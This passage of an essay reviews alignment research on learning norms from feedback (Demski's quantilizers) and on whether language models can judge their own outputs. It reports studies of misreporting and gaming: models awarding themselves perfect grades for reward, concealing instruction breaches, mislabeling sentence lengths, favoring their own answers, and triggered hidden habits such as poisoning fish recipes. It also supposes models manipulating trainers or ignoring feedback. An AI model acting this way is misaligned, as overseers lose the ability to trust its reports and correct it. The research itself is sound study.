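Demski built a model from *quantilizers* to show that one system could meet most of these requirements. A quantilizer takes a source of usually safe options, such as plans a person might suggest, and picks at random from those that score best. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the plans would be catastrophic, and the quantilizer picks from the top 1%. Even if every catastrophic plan scores well, the chance of picking one is at most 0.0001 / 0.01 = 1%. Always picking the highest-scoring plan could be far more dangerous, since a flaw in the scoring might put a catastrophic plan first.

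A quantilizer still needs a scoring rule and a safe source, and Demski's *recursive quantilizers* choose both by quantilizing too. Each candidate is a package containing an answer, a way of scoring packages, and a source of further packages. The system takes the scoring rule from one package and the source from another, uses them to pick a new package, and repeats this until another round makes no difference. A trainer can object to an answer, to a way of scoring answers, or to a way of choosing scoring rules, and the system treats each objection as evidence against the packages involved.

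Demski found two serious faults in this model. The system permanently fixes what a piece of feedback implies, so it can't reinterpret the feedback after learning more about what people mean. Harmful initial packages could also choose harmless-looking successors with subtle bugs, then disappear before the trainer had anything to object to.

Demski proposed a new version in *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020). People supply the first scoring rule and the first safe source, and the system takes their feedback literally in the first round. Later rounds can interpret it more intelligently. In the ideal version, where the system has all the feedback before it starts, the final result still depends on what people said, so they can always influence it by adding more feedback. Demski warns that in a practical version, a partly trained system might start ignoring feedback on matters where it was sure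 that people were wrong.

In the same post he began to doubt that quantilizers were the right starting point. If the first round has a 1% risk of catastrophe and its output becomes the safe source for the second, picking from the top 1% again raises the limit on the risk to 100%. He also expects many value systems to be equally consistent and stable. A process that drifted towards the wrong one would settle there, as Hugo did when he restricted his rule to buses, coins and dice.

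Jérémy, who reviewed the original agenda in 2021 with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, thought language was an awkward example because it has no single standard of correctness. Journalists and novelists, for instance, follow different norms about facts. The reviewers also objected that Demski hadn't defined "feedback", "process" or "learning", and that learning what people really mean by their feedback restates the regress instead of solving it. If a system applies one principle at every level, such as preferring simple hypotheses, something still has to judge how well it applies that principle. If the system examines itself, the result depends heavily on its prior, with no guarantee that different systems will reach the same norms. Jérémy accepted that a research agenda doesn't have to solve the problems it describes, but the last objection is the problem of reflectively consistent settings again,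 and Demski's model doesn't remove it.

A reviewer for the *Alignment Newsletter* doubted that people could give useful feedback at high levels, since people often miss things in the abstract that would be obvious in a concrete case. Demski replied that the system only has to be able to accept such feedback, and could extend what it learned at lower levels to higher ones. He agreed that this would work only if people could tell the system a lot about several levels.

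### From quantilizers to complete feedback

Demski has since continued the work in a series of posts, *Pointing at Normativity*. A later post, "Complete Feedback", drops quantilizers and starts from logical induction, in which credences are market prices and traders profit by correcting them. The trainer can add any trader she likes. If she distrusts how an existing trader reasons, she can cancel its influence by adding one that makes the opposite trades.

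Demski contrasts this with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns only from rewards. Such a system might come to act on the hypothesis that whatever people reward is good, which would give it a reason to manipulate them into giving rewards. The trainer can't use rewards to refute this hypothesis, because it predicts every reward correctly. With complete feedback, she can object to the hypothesis itself.

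The system would accept all the feedback it had already received, but it wouldn't have to trust feedback it expected to get later. The trainer should teach it to distrust anything it could get people to say by manipulating them. Demski thinks complete feedback is in some sense necessary for safety, but not sufficient, since the trainer still has to recognize bad hypotheses. He also leaves open how to prevent a system from modifying itself to ignore feedback it wrongly considers corrupt.

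### What could reveal the mistake?

If Hugo can only reflect on his rule by using it, he can't discover his mistake. Someone else would have to change the rule, and he would have a reason to resist. He might discover the mistake through reflective equilibrium if he accepts something for reasons independent of the rule, such as that the sun will rise, or the theory of probability. If all his judgments came from the rule, they would be in equilibrium with it from the start.

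Demski's approach needs less from the learner. If Hugo were a machine with complete feedback, Petra could mark his rule as bad reasoning even if it fit everything else he believed. She could also object to how he interpreted his ten failures, which is where his own check went wrong. But she can correct only the mistakes she recognizes, so if she also thought coins were due to land tails, she would approve of that part of his rule.

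Two commenters on the Arbital page disagree about how much this matters. One would build a system that defers to what people would endorse on reflection, rather than choose the right prior or decision theory in advance. The other replies that this may only move the error into the part of the system that predicts what people would endorse. That part might learn a simple theory that fits all the human judgments it has seen, and then go badly wrong in a strange case its designers had never studied.

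Ten wrong predictions about the bus can show that the rule is bad without anyone's approval, but only to someone who counts such errors against a rule. Petra does, so Hugo's best chance of discovering that his rule is bad is to let her judge his record before he is convinced that she is right.

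## Can language models tell whether their own outputs follow their norms?

Hugo's best chance was to let Petra judge his record, but developers of language models often have a model grade its own answers. A *language model* is a program that learns from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next, and developers then train it further to act as an assistant. It can write about itself as fluently as about anything else, even when what it writes is false.

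A model needs several abilities to judge its outputs correctly, and it can have some of them without the others. It might detect something about its internal state but be unable to describe any rule it follows. It might also follow a rule it can't describe, or describe a rule perfectly and still misjudge whether its answer complies. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately.

### Access to internal states

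A model's descriptions of its own thinking are weak evidence by themselves, because its training text contains many people's descriptions of their thinking, which it can imitate. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore changed the internal states of Anthropic's models and checked whether their reports changed too. A model processes text in layers, which pass along lists of numbers called *activations*. To find a pattern that stood for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations when he asked the model about bread and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added this pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything.

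Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model coherently reported an injected thought and named it correctly before mentioning the word in any other way. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect a thought. Some of its failures were odd, as when Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model denied noticing anything but added that the ocean remained calm.

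To check whether the injections simply made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey also injected concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answered no, and it didn't say yes any more often.

Another of his experiments is closer to self-assessment. He inserted an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activations from before the reply, it tended to accept the word as intended. The text was the same in both cases, so the model must have been using its earlier internal state as well.

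The 20% figure may understate what models can do. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) finds that Google's open model Gemma 3 27B gained the ability to detect injected thoughts from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before that training, the model reported an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Afterwards it made no false reports, but it detected few injected thoughts. When the researchers removed the internal pattern that makes the model refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false reports rose to 7.3%. Training had apparently taught the model to deny having internal states even when it could have reported on them.

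These experiments used another language model to score free-form replies. Zou, Sun and colleagues avoided this in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026) by giving models a task with exact answers. A prompt contained ten labeled words. The researchers injected a concept at one of the positions or at none, and the model had to name the position or answer "none". A random guess among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

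| Model | Right position, after an injection | "None", without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

These averages cover 100 of the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, so they would probably be lower for concepts picked at random. With random patterns of the same size, accuracy was below chance, which suggests the models weren't just responding to the size of the disturbance.

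Zou and colleagues also found that some components, called *gate heads*, affect whether the model reports a position at all, while others, called *router heads*, affect which position it reports. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their undisturbed values, the model tended to answer "none", even though the router heads still contained the location. A model can therefore contain the information needed for a correct report without giving one.

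Zou and colleagues discuss critics' objection that such results may show only a general ability to detect anomalies. They reply that detecting an internal anomaly is a form of introspection if the report depends on the internal change and the model hasn't inferred the change from its own text. That seems fair, but detecting an anomaly is only a small step towards self-assessment. An injected pattern is like the drug in the volunteer's coffee. These models can sometimes detect it, but they would still have to find out whether it had impaired their reasoning.

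### Does a model use its confidence?

Knowing whether an answer is right would be more useful. Agolli describes an experiment in which Orgad and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict a model's errors from its activations. On one set of questions, the area under the ROC curve was 0.85 for the classifier and 0.74 when they asked the model whether its answers were true.

Some of this information affects what models do. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to answer 1,000 factual questions with four options each. It got 63.7% right. They measured its confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen option, rescaled using other questions so that it matched the model's accuracy more closely. Then they repeated the questions with a fifth option, for not answering, and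 told the model it was better to be "safe than sorry" in doubtful cases. It declined to answer 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would decline, and did so much better than their difficulty did. When that confidence was about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or decline.

Confidence could predict whether the model answers without causing that choice, so the researchers also altered confidence directly. In Gemma 3 27B, they found the pattern of activations that distinguished confident answers from hesitant ones, and added or subtracted it. The model declined 66.5% of questions when they lowered its confidence as far as they could, but only 7.0% when they raised it. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%, as we would expect if it was now attempting questions it would otherwise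 have declined.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, got a much less encouraging result. They told models that a right answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one would lose λ points, and declining would score 0. A model with confidence c should answer only if

c − (1 − c)λ ≥ 0, or c ≥ λ/(1 + λ).

With a penalty of 10 points for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident, and with a penalty of 100, only if it is at least 99% confident. The models hardly ever declined, even at the highest penalties. On a set of very hard expert questions, GPT-5-mini reported an average confidence of 67%. With penalties of 10 or more, its average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, was −0.54. It would have scored −0.09 if it had answered only when its stated confidence met the threshold. Declining every question would have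 scored even better, because its stated confidence was far too high. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

The two studies don't contradict each other, because they tested different models on different questions. In a further experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told models how confident they had to be to answer. The models declined more often as this threshold rose, although Gemma did so only after the researchers reworded the instructions. Wang and colleagues instead told models the penalty for an error and left them to work out the threshold. Perhaps the models can apply a threshold they are given but don't work one out from the penalty. Kumaran and colleagues also found that a model's stated confidence helped to predict when it would decline, even after they accounted for the confidence measured from its probabilities, though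 stated confidence was a worse guide to which answers were right.

### Do models know the rules they follow?

Like Pettit's robot, an agent that obeys a rule because of its wiring may be unable to state it. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. One version learned from recipes in which he had replaced these ingredients. Another got a higher reward the more of the five ingredients it left out. Neither version was given the rule in words.

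When Agarwal asked what the model would personally put in a dish, it left out all five ingredients in 4% of cases before training and in about 90% after training either on examples or by reward. He also asked which ingredients a traditional chef would use that the model would avoid. The original model named 0.48 of the five on average, while the version trained on examples named 0.16 and the version trained by reward named 0.07. The original model had no rule to report, so its 0.48 doesn't measure self-knowledge. The trained versions did have a rule, but they named even fewer of the ingredients it excluded.

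The models may have learned to avoid naming the ingredients rather than to avoid using them. When Agarwal asked what a professional chef would use, the original model mentioned at least one of the five ingredients for 93% of dishes. This fell to 36% after training on examples and 14% after training by reward. A model that has learned not to write "butter" can't easily name butter when asked what it avoids.

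Agarwal found that the failure was specific to listing. When he asked a trained model which ingredients it would personally use, its answer correctly predicted whether each of the five would appear in its recipe 87.8% of the time. Predictions based only on how often it used each ingredient overall could have reached 77.4%. But asking a model what it would put in a dish is almost the same as asking for the recipe, so this may show consistency more than knowledge of a rule.

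Researchers can sometimes get a model to describe a hidden rule it follows. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) studied models that behaved normally until something in the prompt triggered a trained habit, such as adding a poisonous ingredient to fish recipes. The models didn't report these habits when asked. The researchers then trained a small add-on for each model that kept the activations associated with its special training active while the model answered general questions about itself. With the add-on, all seven models with a hidden habit described it at least some of the time. With an earlier add-on, which can be used on many models without retraining, models never reported some habits and described false ones instead. The new method is more reliable, but it requires the data that created the habit, and some of the descriptions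 are still wrong.

### Are a model's predictions about itself?

A model that correctly describes its behavior may only be describing how AI assistants usually behave. To distinguish self-knowledge from this general knowledge, Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, used nine tests of behavior such as lying under pressure, misusing tools and giving in to users. In one test, they measured how often each model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, in each of many school and university subjects. They then asked the model to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 would be perfect, and 0 would mean that the predictions gave no information about which situations were riskier. They also asked the same questions about capable AI systems in general.

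| Information given to the model | Correlation when asked about itself | Correlation when asked about AI in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

A model predicted its own behavior no better when the question was about itself. Other models' predictions about *themselves* were an even better guide to its behavior, with a correlation of 0.35. The models did differ from one another, especially in tests where they acted as agents with policies to follow, but they didn't report these differences. Larger and newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were better at predicting how AI systems behave but not at identifying what was distinctive about themselves.

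Blandfort and Pawar found that, for behaviors where a high rate was harmful, models gave estimates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI systems in general. This resembles the human bias blind spot, although it could have come from training that rewards models for presenting themselves as good assistants. Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of their own behavior. This improved some narrow predictions, but it also changed the models' behavior, so they were partly describing how they had behaved before the training.

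Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, reached a more positive conclusion. They trained versions of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code. Either kind of training can make a model harmful in general, so that it gives dangerous advice or insults people on unrelated topics. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they measured how harmful the models were and asked them to rate themselves, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

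The models trained on trivia rated their own harmfulness at 0.62 on average after the harmful training and 0.14 after the retraining. Untrained models rated themselves close to 0. Across all 15 models, those that behaved more harmfully tended to rate themselves as more harmful, with a rank correlation of 0.79.

A model that has learned to give wrong answers could call itself evil without self-knowledge, simply because that would have been the wrong answer before its training. This can't easily explain why models trained on insecure code also rated themselves as more harmful, though to a lesser degree. Asking the same models about AI systems in general, as Blandfort and Pawar did, would help. If a model described every AI system as evil, its description of itself would be weaker evidence of self-knowledge.

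The retrained models also seem to have underrated their own harmfulness. The harmfulness of the trivia models fell only from 0.71 to 0.43, while their self-ratings returned almost to normal. The two scales may not be directly comparable, since the researchers scored each model's worst answer out of ten. But the smaller models remained quite harmful while describing themselves as nearly harmless.

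Together, the two studies suggest that a model's self-description can reflect a large change in its character without showing where it is likely to misbehave. Such a description would be enough to notice that training had gone badly wrong, but not to decide which of the model's answers to recheck.

### Grading answers against a written norm

Some developers publish the rules that they want their models to follow. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' answers complied with their developers' rules when the models graded themselves. The researchers wrote 20 prompts for each rule. To test a rule about being optimistic but realistic, for example, one prompt was a request for encouragement from a student who had failed an exam. Anthropic's model graded 82% of its own answers as compliant, compared with 76% for OpenAI's model and 64% for Google's. The researchers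 tested Google's model against rules written for an earlier Google chatbot.

A high score could mean that a model behaves well or that it grades itself generously. The scores changed little when the researchers averaged the grades of three developers' models, so generosity is a less likely explanation. But all three graders could share a mistake, and on one rule they did. OpenAI's rules required its model to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice and admit its lack of expertise. When someone's life was in danger, several models gave CPR instructions, and the graders marked this as a breach, following the rule's wording but missing its purpose.

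The rule may be at fault, since the two requirements are hard to satisfy together when someone has stopped breathing. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to check the text of the rules for such conflicts before anyone uses them to train or grade a model. It also points out that outsiders don't know which version of its rules OpenAI used to train a given model, so a grader may be comparing an answer with a norm that the model never learned.

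### Do models favor their own answers?

Testing whether a grader favors its own answers requires an independent way to tell which answers are right. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used programming problems, because running a program shows whether it passes each test. Twelve models judged whether their own programs and each other's would pass. GPT-5's verdicts were right 97% of the time, but it was about 20 times as likely to mark a failure as a pass when the program was its own as when an unrelated model had written it.

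Such a bias hardly affects overall accuracy when a grader's own outputs rarely fail and it mostly grades other models' work. If it wrongly passes 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own, nearly all its verdicts will be right, but its mistakes will still be concentrated in the cases that matter for self-assessment. Agolli's example of a self-assessment that was right 92% of the time had the same structure.

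GPT-5 showed the most bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 1.8 times as likely to pass its own failures, and a few models showed no bias. Part of the effect may come from misunderstanding rather than favoritism. A model that misunderstands a problem will write a program that solves the wrong problem, and the same misunderstanding will make the program look correct when the model grades it. Like the pilot, the model is checking its work with the ability that produced it.

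Hiding who wrote an answer does little to stop models from favoring their own, though it worked quite well on people, who often rejected their own arguments when they thought someone else had made them. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (November 2026), a study of medical answers, found that every model ranked its own answer more favorably than outside models ranked it. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. Models also favored answers from other models in their own family by about as much as their own. They seem to prefer a certain kind of answer, whether or not they recognize it as theirs.

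Using several graders works better. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five models from different families, which reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. On a set of medical conversations, where the criteria were less exact, GPT-5 still rated itself about 4 points higher than a group of other graders.

### Correcting mistakes

A model has to find its mistakes before it can fix them. Jie Huang and colleagues reported in 2024 that asking models to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback usually didn't help, and sometimes made them replace right answers with wrong ones. That result is now mainly of historical interest. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer, and these models often notice a mistake and go back. They can also check their work by running a program or looking something up, instead of relying on their own opinion of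 it.

But longer reasoning doesn't remove every problem that Huang and colleagues' result suggested. When Pombal and colleagues varied models' reasoning effort on an instruction-following test, more effort didn't reduce the models' preference for their own answers. A model also has to know that something needs checking. A failed test can show this for a program, but there is no equivalent for a summary or a piece of advice.

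### When the grade sets the reward

Self-grading becomes riskier if the grades also affect training. In reinforcement learning, a model becomes more likely to produce whatever earns the most reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small models to answer a question and then grade the answer from 0 to 1. In one version, the grade was the reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but the reward came from an outside measure of accuracy.

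When a model's reward is the grade it gives itself, it can easily find the best strategy, which is to give itself a 1 every time, however bad its answers are. If honest grades would average at most r < 1, this strategy raises the average reward by at least 1 − r per answer. Africa and Ting found that the models learned to do this. On a task of summarizing news articles, the average grade exceeded the average accuracy by about 0.92. Llama 3.1 8B gave itself nearly perfect grades while its accuracy stayed around 0.05.

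When the grade didn't affect the reward, the gap was still about 0.55. Some of that may come from the accuracy measure, which counts how many words a summary shares with a reference summary and can give a good summary a low score. The difference between the two versions is better evidence, because only the source of the reward changed. The effect was also much smaller on tasks with clear answers. For example, models whose grades set their reward inflated those grades by only about 0.20 when judging whether film reviews were positive.

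These models were small, and raising a grade is about the simplest way to cheat. A more capable model might learn that its self-assessments influence whether people trust or release it, and inflate them even if they don't affect its reward.

### Rewarding honest admissions

OpenAI tried to remove a model's incentive to hide its breaches by rewarding self-assessment separately. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a *confession*, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and mentions anything uncertain. Another model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting a breach.

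In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote sentences of other lengths but labeled them "(12)" and "(18)". Its confession then reported that it had tried to meet the requirement and failed.

In tests meant to provoke misbehavior, the model broke an instruction and didn't confess in an average of 4.4% of all cases. The share of breaches it didn't confess depends on how often it broke instructions. If it did so in half the cases, for instance, it didn't confess about 9% of its breaches.

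OpenAI also tested what happens when the model can fool the grader, using a weak model to score both the answers and the confessions. The answers got worse as the model learned to exploit the grader, but the confessions became more accurate. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a story that survives scrutiny. This is plausible for a miscounted sentence, but it may be less so for a breach that can't be seen in the answer, because the grader would have little to check a false story against.

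Almost all the unconfessed breaches occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't recognized its mistake. Confessions are therefore better at revealing recognized breaches than unrecognized ones. A pilot who wrongly thinks the daytime fuel reserve is 20 minutes could report honestly every day without mentioning that she was breaking the rule. OpenAI also obtained these results on its own model, in what it calls a proof of concept.

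### Could a model hold a norm?

On Bilgrami's account, an agent holds a norm if she is prepared to accept criticism for breaching it and to try to do better. A confession meets at most the first of these conditions. OpenAI states that confessions reveal bad behavior but don't prevent it, and by design an admission has no effect on the reward for the answer. Someone who admitted every breach but never tried to change wouldn't hold the norm. OpenAI could use the confessions to train a better model, but then OpenAI, not the model, would be trying to improve.

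Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that no test of behavior could show that a language model has made a commitment, because a commitment depends on one's position among others and not on one's abilities. He builds on the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that people make commitments by taking part in a practice of asking one another for reasons. A person who makes a claim can be challenged, and loses standing with others if she can't defend it. A language model's outputs enter this practice, but only people assess them and bear the consequences. Fenoglio accepts that models have some ability to report their internal states, but he thinks this shows only a causal link between a state and a report. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system the position that commitment requires.

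Philosophers on the other side think an AI system could in principle be a moral agent if it were organized in a complex enough way, with the right capacities for reasoning, interacting and making judgments about norms. They can point out that people use behavior to decide whom to hold responsible. Adults start to hold a child to a promise when she can understand it and responds to reminders. If her behavior matters, it is hard to see why a machine's shouldn't. Fenoglio could reply that adults give the child this standing rather than discover it by testing her. But they would be wrong to give it to a toddler who couldn't understand promises, so the child's abilities must be at least part of what justifies giving it to her.

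Even if a model could hold norms, it would be hard to tell which ones. Agarwal's models conformed to a rule about ingredients, but they seem to have learned something cruder that also kept them from describing other people's cooking. Fleig-Goldstein's test of commitment is whether a model keeps finding the best available way to follow a norm as this becomes harder. In a further test, closer to what Bilgrami requires, a researcher could show a model its own confession, ask it to try again, and see whether it fixes the breaches it admitted, including on tasks where it isn't rewarded for doing so.
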